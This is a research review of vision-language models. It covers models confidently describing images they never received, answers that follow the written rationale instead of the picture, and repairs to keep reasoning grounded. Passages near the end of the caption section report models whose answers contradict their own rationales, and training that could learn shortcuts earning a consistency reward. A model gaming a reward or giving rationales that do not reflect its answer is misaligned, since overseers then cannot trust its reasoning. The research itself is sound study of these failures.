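Researchers outside the companies also found high rates. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories and sent them to models without the images. They call it a mirage when a model describes the missing image with no sign of doubt. On average, this happened in over 60% of responses from models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro claimed to read the number BYR 3342 on a Texas licence plate and to count exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked about medical images it had not been given, it often diagnosed serious conditions.

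The rates were high whether thinking was on, reduced, or off. They rose to 90–100% for most models when the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. The models detected the missing image more often in the companies' consumer apps, but mentioning an attachment in the prompt removed most of that advantage.

These rates are hard to reconcile with the 9% OpenAI reported for GPT-5, though the questions differ. Some questions in *Mirage* include the sentence "Answer based on the image", which implies that an image is present.

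A model can invent a description and still answer correctly. Asadi and colleagues ran four commercial models on six image and video benchmarks with and without the visual input. On average, accuracy without the input was 70–80% of accuracy with it. This ratio exaggerates how much the models could infer from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% on MMMU-Pro with images and 47.9% without, a ratio of 63%. With four options, random guessing would produce a ratio of 33%.

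They also removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without an image, which left only 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions. On these, GPT-5.1 fell to 67.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at about 68%, which reversed their order. This filter is also too strict. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one is right 58% of the time, so many of the removed questions may require the image.

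Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images on three benchmarks. Its accuracy was lower on all three when they told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they did not. They conclude that a model behaving as if it had an image can use cues in the question that it does not use when guessing openly. Their guessing prompt also asked for a reason, so the change in wording could explain some of the difference. Either way, asking a model to guess is not a reliable way to find questions it can answer without the image.

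A simple check is to compare M(I, q), the model's response with the image, to M(∅, q), its response without one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label answers that may not depend on the image. The label is only a proxy, because a model can use the image and still give the same answer it would have given without it.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces the behaviour to ordinary training, which never includes a missing or mismatched image. A model that ignores the image can do almost as well in training as one that uses it, and nothing teaches it what to do when there is none. The paper's account is that the model fills the gap with the images that its training data make likely:

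P(a | q) ≈ Σ P̂(v | q) × P(a | v, q)

The sum runs over possible images v, and P̂(v | q) is how strongly the training data lead the model to expect each image after question q. People tend to publish pictures of noteworthy things, so the picture the model imagines is likely to be noteworthy too. This would explain why Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed so many serious conditions from medical images that did not exist.

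The paper also measured how much the image contributed in ten domains. At least one of five commercial models answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the image. The accuracy gained from the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points across the domains, so a test on everyday photographs may be weak evidence of whether the same model uses charts or scans.

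## Twin pictures that show whether the answer follows the image or the text

When small open models answer directly whether one object is to the left or right of another, mirroring the photograph usually changes their answer. Once they have written out their reasoning, mirroring the photograph almost never changes the answer, even though the photograph is still in the prompt. Experiments from November 2026 trace how models come to rely on a written statement instead of the picture, and why this sometimes raises accuracy and sometimes lowers it. Of six frontier models, three followed a changed picture despite what they had written and three did not, but the two groups also differed in whether they could reason before answering.

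### The twin test

Deleting the image partway through a rationale shows whether a model still needs it, but not which of the two the model follows when image and text disagree. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, created such disagreements on purpose. The main test has four steps:

1. The model receives a picture and a question with two possible answers, and writes a short rationale after the words "Let's think step by step".
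2. A program removes the sentence that states the final answer, because the model could otherwise simply copy it. The rest of the rationale stays fixed.
3. The model receives the question and its own rationale again, once with the original picture and once with a twin, a picture for which the opposite answer is correct.
4. It has to choose an option at once, with no further reasoning.

The image effect here is how much less often the model gives the original picture's correct answer when the twin replaces that picture. For comparison, Zhang measured this effect when the model answered directly, with no rationale in the prompt.

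There were three kinds of twins. For 151 photographs with a left-or-right question and no legible text, the twin was the mirror image. Another 233 pairs showed two cut-out objects pasted onto a photograph, and the two versions differed only in which object was on top. The last kind were drawings of two overlapping shapes, with the shapes exchanged in the twin. The averages for seven open models with up to 8 billion weights were:

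| Pictures | Image effect, direct answering | Image effect, own rationale held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored photographs | 69.6 | 3.4 |
| Pasted objects | 20.5 | 3.0 |
| Drawn shapes | 31.0 | 4.9 |

On the mirrored photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B dropped from 86.1 points to 1.3. The least affected model, InternVL3.5-8B, still dropped from 81.5 to 10.6.

A model whose answer follows its own reasoning is not necessarily making a mistake. Most of these rationales were true of the original picture and became false only because Zhang swapped it. The more worrying cases are the 125 rationales on the mirrored photographs that were already false for the original. The correct picture was in the prompt each time, and no model used it to correct the answer.

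The image effect also shrinks in larger models. On the drawn shapes, it fell for Qwen3-VL-32B from 92.8 points under direct answering to 0.1 with a rationale. The 0.1 is too low because the program left some concluding phrases in the rationale. Two stricter rules for removing them gave effects of 14.1 and 24.2 points, so the picture still had some influence, but far less than under direct answering.

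### Length and forgetting

Two simpler explanations could also account for lower accuracy after reasoning. Any extra text might disturb the answer, or the model's attention might shift from the image to the text. Zhang tested both on 2,850 questions about position and depth. One condition replaced the rationale with neutral sentences about the history of paper making, cut to the same length. Another showed the model the image again after its own rationale.

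| Model | Direct | Own rationale | Neutral text | Own rationale, image shown again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.3% | 71.5% | 79.8% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.9% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 82.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89.6% | 84.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.4% | 67.2% | 74.1% | 68.0% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 74.5% | 72.8% | 74.4% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 87.6% | 91.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 92.8% | 91.4% | 92.8% | – |
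| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.3% | 85.8% | 84.0% | 85.9% |

Neutral text left every model within 2.3 points of its direct score, and showing the image again recovered at most 0.8 points. Most of the change must therefore come from the content of the rationale. The neutral text had this small effect only when it was a finished message and the request for an answer came in a new one. When the answer followed in the same message, accuracy fell by up to 9.3 points because the text changed the models' preference for one option letter over the other.

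These rationales were short, with averages between about 50 and 310 tokens, so the result does not rule out forgetting over thousands of tokens. The size of the losses also depends heavily on one set of 500 drawings, Synthetic Depth. Reasoning lowered the eight models' scores by an average of 3.9 points over all the questions, but by 2.1 points without those drawings.

### Three stages of an error

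Suppose a drawing shows a circle covering one corner of a square, and the question is "Is the square behind the circle?" The correct answer is yes. Zhang's account of how a model that can see this still answers no has three stages:

1. The model writes a false relation, such as "The square is on top of the circle".
2. The answer follows the text. The model answers no, and would do so whichever shape was in front in the picture.
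3. Alternatively, the model writes the true relation, "The circle is in front of the square", but then chooses the wrong option, as if this meant that the square was not behind the circle.

The seven models had 3,014 losses on three sets of drawn shapes, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra classified them by reading the rationales:

| Last relation in the rationale, before the conclusion | Share of losses |
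|---|---|
| False | 56.6% |
| True, but the model chose the wrong option | 23.8% |
| None stated | 19.6% |

The second stage has no separate share because it turns a false relation into a wrong answer. It also turns true relations into right answers. Among 2,502 rescues on the same drawings, 75.3% had a true relation in the rationale.

The results differed widely between models. A false relation preceded 96% of Qwen3-VL-8B's losses but only 23% of Molmo-7B-D's. In 61% of its losses, Molmo wrote a true relation but chose the wrong option, mainly when the question reversed the wording of the relation. In one test, Zhang inserted a true sentence of the form "F is in front of K" into Molmo's rationales. Molmo then correctly answered 99.0% of questions asking whether F was in front of K, but only 17.1% of those asking whether K was behind F. This is a failure to understand language, so better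 image perception would not fix it.

Molmo's figures also depend on how Zhang divided the text. If the removed conclusions count as part of what Molmo wrote, false relations become its most common problem, at about 64%.

### The sentence that changes the answer

To find where a rationale goes wrong, Zhang asked for an answer after each sentence. In rationales that ended in a loss, the probability of the correct option fell below 0.5 at one sentence and stayed there. Two to three sentences earlier, it had averaged 0.73. A fall was expected because Zhang selected rationales that ended in a wrong answer, but the content of the sentence where it happened is informative. On the Synthetic Depth drawings, the two AI judges found that 88.0% of these sentences contradicted the picture, compared with 9.4% of similar sentences from rationales that led to correct answers. Zhang checked 24 sentences by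 hand and agreed with the judges on 23.

Among 120 of Qwen3-VL-8B's rationales that ended in a loss, 58.3% contained an earlier false relation that hardly affected the answer. The probability of the correct option fell by 0.4 percentage points at the earlier sentence and by 90.6 at the decisive one. The earlier sentences mostly described how the shapes overlapped, while the decisive ones more often contained an explicit word such as "behind". Counting the false statements in a rationale therefore does little to identify which of them caused the error.

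Editing the rationale gives the most direct evidence that the text affects the answer. Zhang replaced the first relation in Qwen3-VL-32B's rationales and let the model continue writing. The model scored 96.4% on these questions when it answered directly, 99.2% after a true replacement, and 17.6% after a false one. With a true replacement, five of six smaller models also beat their direct scores, by 14.3 to 34.9 points. The sixth, Molmo, lost 12.3 points, mostly because it had trouble with reversed wording. A neutral replacement did not help, because the models went on to write new false relations.

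The correct information may still be inside the model when it writes the wrong relation. A simple classifier identified which shape was actually in front from the internal state of three models at that point, with 88% to 93% accuracy. Accuracy was still 69% to 78% with a blank grey picture, so much of this came from clues in the text, but the picture clearly helped. That made it reasonable to look for repairs at the answer step, and Zhang tried several.

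### Why the written relation is wrong

Objects low in a photograph are often close to the camera, and many models have learned this pattern. One set of 1,600 questions uses drawings in which neither a shape's height in the image nor its size reveals whether it is in front, so overlap is the only useful clue. Four of the seven models still picked the lower shape as closer in 85% to 96% of their direct answers.

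Written reasoning weakened this habit in all 13 open models that Zhang tested for it. This usually helped the models that relied on the habit. InternVL3.5-38B, for example, gained 11.6 points on these drawings. But it can also make a model stop using a clue that works. In the Synthetic Depth drawings, the front shape is almost always visibly larger, so a model can answer correctly from size alone. Written reasoning lowered the scores of five of the seven models on those drawings by 8.4 to 25.8 points. Qwen3-VL-32B, which read overlaps very well when it answered directly, read them less well when it reasoned in writing.

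The question also biased the text. In 69.5% of the false relations, the text favoured the shape that was the subject of the question. When Qwen3-VL-8B was asked about a hexagon in a pair of twin pictures, its text placed the hexagon "on top" in both, although its direct answers changed correctly between them.

### Accounting for gains and losses

Because the answer usually follows the text, reasoning should help when the written relation is more accurate than the direct answer. Zhang expresses this with four quantities, measured on questions where the model writes a relation:

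- D is the accuracy of direct answers.
- W is the share of written relations that are true.
- a_T is how often the answer agrees with a true relation.
- a_F is how often the answer agrees with a false relation.

With two options, a model is right if it agrees with a true relation or disagrees with a false one, so its accuracy with reasoning is a_T × W + (1 − a_F) × (1 − W). Subtracting D and rearranging gives:

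- change in accuracy = (W − D) + A
- A = (1 − a_F) × (1 − W) − a_W, where a_W = (1 − a_T) × W

A, the answer-step term, counts the questions on which the model contradicts a false relation and subtracts those on which it contradicts a true one.

On the 1,600 questions, reasoning gave Qwen3-VL-32B 150 losses and 54 rescues, so its accuracy changed by (54 − 150) ÷ 1,600 = −6.0 points, from 96.3% to 90.3%. The model wrote a relation for 99.1% of the questions. Of those relations, 90.6% were true, compared with 96.3% of its direct answers, so W − D is −5.7 points. Its answers almost always agreed with its text, so A is only −0.1, and nearly all of the drop occurred before the model chose an option. The other 0.2 points come from rounding and the roughly 14 questions with no written relation.

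Other models reach their totals in different ways:

| Model | Losses | Rescues | W − D (points) | A (points) | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 150 | 54 | −5.7 | −0.1 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 252 | 227 | +0.8 | −1.9 | −1.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 301 | 91 | +5.0 | −17.4 | −13.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 216 | 292 | +12.4 | −6.3 | +4.8 |

Molmo's written relations were more accurate than its direct answers, but it lost far more accuracy when it turned them into options. Qwen3-VL-8B's net change was small, even though 479 of its answers went from right to wrong or the reverse. InternVL3-8B wrote no relation for about a sixth of the questions, so its two terms do not add up to the net change.

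The formula only shows where accuracy was gained or lost. It can locate a problem but cannot predict one, because W is known only after the model has written its rationales. It is also useful for ordinary photographs. On two sets of depth questions about them, W − D alone matched the change in accuracy to within 1.3 points on average. The written relation was less accurate than the direct answer in 11 of 13 combinations of model and test, and errors at the answer step were rare.

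Gains and losses can cancel out in a broader test. On 767 other questions about photographs, reasoning changed each of the seven models' overall accuracy by between −3.1 and +1.3 points, and none of the changes was significant. Yet it lowered accuracy by an average of 7.2 points on one set of depth questions and raised it by 8.6 on questions about which object is higher.

Two open reasoning models, MiMo-VL-7B-RL and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, gained 5.7 and 8.2 points on the drawings when they reasoned. They followed their own text as closely as the other models did, but that text was more accurate than their direct answers.

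### Frontier models on hard drawings

Zhang also tested the six commercial models listed in the table below. Five answered at least 99% of the ordinary twin questions correctly, so Zhang made a harder set of 576 questions with thin overlaps, low contrast, blur, noise and distracting shapes. Small open models score only slightly above chance on it.

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a model's answers distinguish the two depth orders, after removing any bias towards one answer. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and an unbiased model with 85% accuracy scores about 2.1.

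| Model | Direct accuracy | With visible reasoning | Losses | Rescues | Sensitivity, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.7% | 96.9% | 3 | 4 | 3.66 → 3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.3% | 93.2% | 3 | 14 | 2.72 → 2.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 20 | 17 | 2.08 → 2.04 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 77.4% | 78.8% | 35 | 43 | 1.50 → 1.60 |
| HY4 | 69.2% | 70.9% | 58 | 68 | 0.99 → 1.08 |
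| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 61.0% | 59.4% | 66 | 57 | 0.56 → 0.48 |

Visible reasoning did not significantly lower any model's sensitivity, and it raised GPT-6 Astra's. The models' answers always agreed with the relations they wrote, and those relations were about as accurate as their direct answers. When the direct answer was right, Gemini wrote a false relation 0.5% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 0.6%, Claude 4.1% and DeepSeek 19.1%. DeepSeek made up for most of these errors by writing correct relations in cases where its direct answer was wrong.

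The "direct" answers in this table often followed hidden reasoning, because Zhang left the models at a high reasoning setting. Only Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek had a setting that turned reasoning off completely and could be confirmed to produce no reasoning tokens. Compared with no reasoning, visible reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-Max's sensitivity by 0.16 and raised DeepSeek's by 0.11, but neither change was significant. Hidden reasoning alone lowered Qwen3.8-Max's sensitivity from 1.76 to 1.50 and raised DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.56.

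When Zhang replaced the drawings with a plain grey image, five of the models wrote in at least 99.3% of their replies that the shapes were not there. Gemini, the most accurate model on the real drawings, described faint shapes in 9.3% of its replies to the hard questions and 17.3% of its replies to the easier set. In those replies, it correctly named the shape that had been in front in the original drawing about half the time, the same rate as guessing.

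### Which models look again

Zhang then ran the twin test on the frontier models. In a new message, Zhang gave each model either the original picture or its twin, along with the model's own earlier rationale without the conclusion, and asked for only the option letter. For comparison, the models also wrote a new rationale for each picture. The test used 150 questions from the hard set and 150 from the easier drawings.

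| Model | New rationale for each picture (hard) | Own rationale held fixed (hard) | Own rationale held fixed (easier) | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.3 | 92.0 | 100 | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.0 | 90.0 | 100 | On most hard questions |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 100 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58.0 | 1.3 | 4.7 | Off |
| HY4 | 44.0 | 4.1 | 10.7 | Off, with some exceptions |
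| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.3 | 2.7 | 12.8 | Off |

The first three models followed the changed picture about as well with the old rationale as without one. The others could read the drawings when they wrote a new rationale, but when they had the old one, their answers mostly followed it.

This difference is hard to interpret because, as the last column shows, the three models that kept to their text are the three that Zhang queried with reasoning off, while Claude produced hidden reasoning on every question with a twin. A model that reasons again can compare the picture with its earlier text, so the extra reasoning might explain the whole difference.

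GPT-6 Astra sometimes skipped reasoning, but its results in those cases were mixed. On five hard questions where it did not reason for either picture, it ignored the change every time, but on 59 of the easier questions it followed the picture every time without reasoning. However, the model determined when to reason, and it may have skipped reasoning where the picture was especially clear. Rerunning Qwen3.8-Max with reasoning turned on at the answer step would be a better test.

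Looking at the picture again can reveal that it has changed, but a model may still repeat the error that made its rationale false. Claude's image effect was 90.2 points on the 133 hard questions where its rationale was true of the original picture, but −52.9 on the 17 where the rationale was already false. A negative value means that the answers changed with the picture, but in the wrong direction. In at least nine of the 17 cases, Claude gave the correct answer for the original picture only after Zhang had swapped in the twin, for which that answer was wrong. It apparently misread the overlap the same way in both pictures.

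Zhang did not test GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Both can reason before answering, so they may behave more like the first group, but this is a guess.

### Misleading captions and faulty rationales

Zhang's models wrote their own false statements, whereas Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) supplied them in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*. They put a misleading caption before the question or started the model's reasoning with a false description of the picture. Both changes substantially lowered accuracy on questions about counting and spatial relations for five open reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

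Following the false statement with a short expression of doubt, such as "but I could be wrong", restored much of the lost accuracy. Adding "I'm not sure" as an answer option did not help, because the models seldom chose it and their accuracy tended to fall further. This suggests that the false text had misled them, not just made them uncertain.

The false text misled four commercial models, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, much less. They often recognised that the caption conflicted with the picture but did not resolve the conflict consistently. Sometimes a model reinterpreted the picture to fit the caption, such as by treating a cooler as a "bucket". The comparison is less exact for faulty rationales. Outside researchers cannot write the start of a commercial model's reasoning, so Zhao and colleagues had to instruct those models to begin with the false text.

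The open models did not always follow their rationales. In the *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, one model reasons at length that a room has a single curtain and then chooses the option for two. The models that best resisted a faulty start to their reasoning were also the most likely to contradict it in their answers. They kept the right answer by disregarding the text, which is good for accuracy but makes the rationale useless for checking the answer.

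This limits how far Zhang's second stage applies to reasoning models. MiMo-VL and GLM-4.1V nearly always followed what they had written, while some of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested did not. Training may be part of the reason. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with rewards for correct answers, its accuracy rose but its answers agreed less often with its rationales. Including misleading captions in the training made the model better at resisting them, but helped less against faulty rationales. Rewarding agreement between rationale and answer restored consistency. But combining this reward with the misleading examples made training unstable, and the model could learn shortcuts that earned the reward without using the picture better.

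## Attempts to keep the reasoning tied to the image

Researchers have tried to keep a model's reasoning tied to the image as the model writes it, without retraining. They have changed how the model selects its words, redirected its attention, shown it parts of the image again, and had a second model check its claims. Most of these methods raise accuracy or reduce invented details compared with ordinary chain-of-thought. Where researchers have also measured gains over direct answering, those gains are usually smaller, and in the most thorough set of tests no method reliably beat direct answering.

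### Two baselines for a repair

A repair's gain over direct answering has two parts:

gain over direct answering = gain over chain-of-thought + (chain-of-thought accuracy − direct accuracy)

Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right when it answers directly and 70% when it uses chain-of-thought, and a repair raises its accuracy with reasoning to 79%. That is a nine-point gain over chain-of-thought alone, but a user would still get more correct answers without any reasoning.

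The results below come mostly from open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Several of the repairs require access to the model's token probabilities or internal states, so outside researchers cannot apply them to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Commercial models may also need these repairs less, since visible reasoning did not significantly lower the sensitivity of any of the six that Zhang tested.

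### Combining two predictions

Yamaguchi and colleagues had found that an unrelated scene graph barely changed Gemma 3's scores, so they tried to make answers depend more on the rationale. Their method, rationale-enhanced decoding, has three steps:

1. The model writes a rationale from the image and the question, as usual.
2. For each token of the answer, it makes two predictions. One uses the image and question without the rationale, and the other uses the rationale and question without the image.
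3. A program multiplies the two probabilities for every possible token, and the model selects from the result.

In the notation used earlier, with a standing for the next token of the answer:

P_new(a) ∝ P(a | I, q) × P(a | r, q)^λ

The number λ sets the weight of the rationale. Suppose the image makes "yes" 60% likely and "no" 40%, while the rationale makes them 20% and 80% likely. With λ = 1, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, which gives "no" a probability of 73% after normalization.

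The first factor is simply direct answering. If λ were 0, the method would ignore the rationale and give the direct answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose λ from five values between 0.1 and 10 according to scores on separate validation questions. Where rationales are poor, a low λ can therefore keep the method close to direct answering. The accuracies with ordinary text rationales included:

| Test and model | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Combined predictions |
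|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, Gemma-3-12B | 45.34% | 41.76% | 46.07% |
| GQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.88% | 46.70% | 61.06% |
| TextVQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.76% | 70.32% | 77.98% |
| MathVista, Gemma-3-12B | 52.10% | 53.50% | 54.80% |
| MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.70% | 61.30% | 70.60% |

On GQA, the average gain across four models was 5.9 points over chain-of-thought but only 0.8 over direct answering. On MathVista, it was about four points over chain-of-thought and three over direct answering, so the rationales did help with mathematics. The largest gain over direct answering, 18 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on SEED-Bench, is harder to trust. Qwen's direct score there was 58.13%, while Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B, a weaker model on most of the other tests, scored 72.57%. Something other than perception, such as the answer format, may have lowered Qwen's direct score.

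Making the answer depend on the rationale also makes a bad rationale more harmful. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 61.92% on GQA under the new method when it used its own scene graphs. Scene graphs written by GPT-4 raised the score to 63.11%, and unrelated ones lowered it to 41.74%, 19 points below direct answering.

The starting point of this work seems to conflict with Zhang's finding that answers follow the written text. This may be because Zhang's rationales usually stated the relation the question asked about. A general description or scene graph may not contain the answer, so the model still has to get it from the image.

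With Gemma-3-12B, the method took 68% longer per question than direct answering. It was slightly faster than ordinary chain-of-thought, because each of the two predictions has a shorter input, but needed somewhat more memory.

### Divergent thinking

Another approach is to find where in a rationale models invent details and intervene only there. Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, had GPT-5 label the steps in R1-OneVision's rationales as normal or associative, and three annotators checked the labels. In an associative step, the model infers something it associates with what it sees, such as a cup from a juice stall. Ma and colleagues call this "divergent thinking" and found that the hallucination rate was about five times as high in these steps as in normal ones.

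Some of that difference may come from the labels, since a judge could call a step associative because they noticed an invented object in it.

To find such steps automatically, Ma and colleagues use a score called visual entropy. They treat the final internal state of each visual token as a prediction of a word. For a candidate word w, this gives a probability pᵢ(w) for each of the m visual tokens:

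E(w) = −Σ pᵢ(w) log pᵢ(w) ÷ log m

E is 0 if all the support for "cup" comes from one part of the image, and 1 if the support is spread evenly over the whole image. These limits hold only if the m probabilities add up to 1, so the published formula probably leaves out a rescaling step.

When the word the model is about to write has a score above 0.5, the method lowers the probability of every candidate according to its own score:

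P_new(w) ∝ P(w) × e^(−0.75 × E(w))

A candidate with a score of 1 keeps 47% of its weight, while a candidate with a score of 0 keeps all of it.

In three reasoning models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, the correction reduced the share of image descriptions with an invented object from 22–24% to 15–16% and raised accuracy on MathVista and MMStar by 0.7 to 1.4 points. Applying it only at high scores was important for mathematics. When Ma and colleagues applied it to one model's entire rationale, invented objects fell by nearly as much, but accuracy on MathVista dropped from 62.6% to 61.4%, whereas the selective version raised it to 64.0%. The correction adds little time because the model can compute the image probabilities once, before it starts writing.

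All these comparisons are between reasoning models with and without the repair, and none include direct answering. Liu and colleagues had found that R1-OneVision and similar models hallucinated more than the ordinary models they were built from, so part of the improvement may only reverse the increase in hallucination from reasoning training. The rate of invented objects would also fall if the repair made descriptions shorter.

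### Steering attention

Each layer of a model contains several attention heads, which draw on earlier tokens in parallel and can specialise in different things. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, measured how well these heads focus on the part of the image that matters. They used 1,450 questions from TextVQA, about text in photographs, for which annotators had marked the relevant regions. Their measure is a ratio:

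focus = average attention per relevant visual token ÷ average attention per visual token

A ratio above 1 means that an attention head attends more to the relevant region than to the image as a whole. Prompting the model to reason lowered both the ratio and accuracy compared with direct answering. A prompt that guided the model to the relevant region raised the ratio above its level with direct answering.

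Peng and colleagues attribute the errors to attention that spreads out during reasoning. But they measured attention at the last token of the question, before the model had written any rationale, so a gradual loss of image information over a long rationale cannot explain the difference they found. The instruction to reason apparently immediately changes what the model extracts from the image.

Their repair works without marked regions:

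1. For each head, measure how much attention it gives the image and how widely it spreads that attention.
2. Select the heads that give the image a lot of attention and concentrate it on a small area.
3. Use these heads to estimate which regions are relevant to the question.
4. Strengthen their attention to those regions while the model writes.

The selection is necessary because the two measures in the first step usually rise together, with correlations above 0.9 in five models. Heads that attend strongly to the image therefore tend to spread their attention widely, and the useful heads are the exceptions whose attention is narrow.

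Peng and colleagues report gains of 1 to 6 points across models of different sizes. On TextVQA, direct answering beat reasoning, so part of any gain over reasoning would only recover the accuracy that reasoning had lost. The best adjustment also varies between models. In *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025), strengthening only the heads involved in perception raised Kimi-VL's score on MMStar by 6.71% but lowered Ocean-R1's by 1.51%.

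### Adding parts of the image to the rationale

Attention can also be a poor guide to what matters in a picture. On 1,000 questions, Li and Ma (2025), in *AIM-CoT*, compared the regions that models attended to most with the objects named in the question and the correct answer. In over 75% of cases, the overlap was below half. They therefore chose regions by how much each one reduces the model's uncertainty:

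1. The model writes a description of the image for the question at hand, leaving out details it is unsure of.
2. It begins its rationale. When its attention to the image jumps sharply from one token to the next, a program pauses it.
3. The program collects candidate regions, some with high attention and some at random.
4. It adds the region that most reduces uncertainty about the next token, and repeats this until it has a set number of regions.
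5. The model continues writing with these regions in its context and a note to treat them as supplementary.

The formula for the fourth step is:

information gain = H(next token | context) − H(next token | context, region)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If two words are equally likely, H is 1 bit. If adding a region makes one of them 90% likely, H falls to 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits. The gain is the same whether the more likely word is right or wrong.

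Li and Ma included direct answering as a baseline. On ScienceQA, without demonstrations, the accuracies were:

| Model | Direct | Scene graph first | AIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 47.7% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 53.9% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.3% | 56.4% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 73.5% | 73.4% | 76.8% |

AIM-CoT beat direct answering by 1.1 to 5.4 points. These are real gains rather than recovered losses, because the scene-graph prompt had not seriously hurt performance.

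However, better regions explain only a small part of the gains in accuracy. On M3CoT, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, AIM-CoT's regions matched the relevant objects in 65.2% of cases, compared with 18.7% for regions chosen by attention. But when Li and Ma had AIM-CoT choose regions by attention instead, Chameleon-7B's accuracy fell only from 31.4% to 30.6%. They did not measure whether the model invented details. They report an average running time less than 1.36 times that of an efficient baseline.

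Some reasoning models use a tool to crop or enlarge part of the image. PixelReasoner-7B, which Ma and colleagues tested, reasons with cropped images. Before any repair, 22.0% of its descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 23.2% for R1-OneVision, which reasons only in text. The two models also differ in training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of cropping. A better test would run one model on the same questions with the tool on and off, and also have it answer directly.

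### Checking each claim with a second model

The repairs so far use signals from inside the model. Uppaal and colleagues instead had a stronger model read the rationale and look for errors:

1. The reasoning model writes its rationale.
2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares it with the image and identifies the first step that describes the picture wrongly.
3. The reasoning model rewrites that step, with up to three attempts.
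4. It continues from the new step, and the checking starts again.

They tested this on four open reasoning models with 7 billion weights. MMEvalPro and MMVP, like HallusionBench, mainly test perception.

| Model and test | Unfaithful descriptive steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite, MMEvalPro | 13.4% → 4.8% | 78.7% → 82.8% |
| ThinkLite, HallusionBench | 22.0% → 7.9% | 55.3% → 64.3% |
| ThinkLite, MMVP | 8.4% → 1.7% | 35.0% → 39.7% |
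| MM-Eureka, MMVP | 6.9% → 3.1% | 30.7% → 37.3% |
| Ocean-R1, MMVP | 8.2% → 1.4% | 41.3% → 41.7% |
| OpenVLThinker, MMVP | 11.8% → 2.3% | 50.7% → 47.7% |

The rationales improved in every case, but accuracy did not always improve. OpenVLThinker answered nine fewer of 300 questions correctly, a drop that could be due to chance. ThinkLite's gain on HallusionBench, which has about 1,000 questions, is too large to be due to chance.

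The choice of checker strongly affects how many unfaithful steps remain, but fewer invented details in the rationale evidently do not guarantee better answers. When ThinkLite checked its own steps on MMVP, unfaithful steps fell only to 6.5% and accuracy fell from 35.0% to 33.3%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the checker, unfaithful steps fell to 2.1%, almost as low as with Claude, but accuracy was 32.0%.

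Claude 4 Sonnet, a model closely related to the checker, judged which steps were faithful. If both models miss the same unfaithful steps, the table overstates how much the rationales improved.

The checker rejected 5,532 steps, and 2,217 of them (40%) still failed after three rewrites. Uppaal and colleagues think the model could not detect the relevant detail in these cases. Their procedure keeps the last attempt and continues, but a more cautious system could decline to answer.

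The method requires extra computation because it calls the stronger model repeatedly and generates new text after every correction. Uppaal and colleagues did not compare its results with those of the same models answering directly. Another useful baseline would be to ask Claude the original question, as a user with access to it could do.

### Resampling the sentence that changes the answer

Zhang tested several repairs against both baselines. One of them builds on the finding that a single sentence often turns a correct answer into a wrong one:

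1. The model answers directly, and a program records the answer.
2. The model writes a rationale. After each sentence, the program checks how likely the model is to give its original answer.
3. If a sentence lowers this probability from at least 50% to below 50%, the model writes up to four replacements, and the program keeps the first that preserves the original answer.
4. If all four fail, the program deletes the sentence and the model continues without it.

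The procedure never uses the correct answer. Zhang tested it on twelve combinations of four open models and three sets of drawings. In the six combinations where reasoning had significantly lowered accuracy, resampling recovered 9.8 to 21.8 points. Compared only with chain-of-thought, this would look like one of the most successful repairs.

Across all twelve combinations, accuracy differed from direct answering by −6.4 to +0.6 points. Only five of the differences were significant, all of them losses. The procedure works against any sentence that moves the model away from its first answer, even one that corrects a mistake. It eliminated 59% to 96% of the corrections that ordinary reasoning had produced. On the drawings where reasoning had helped, accuracy was 2.9 to 5.0 points lower than with chain-of-thought.

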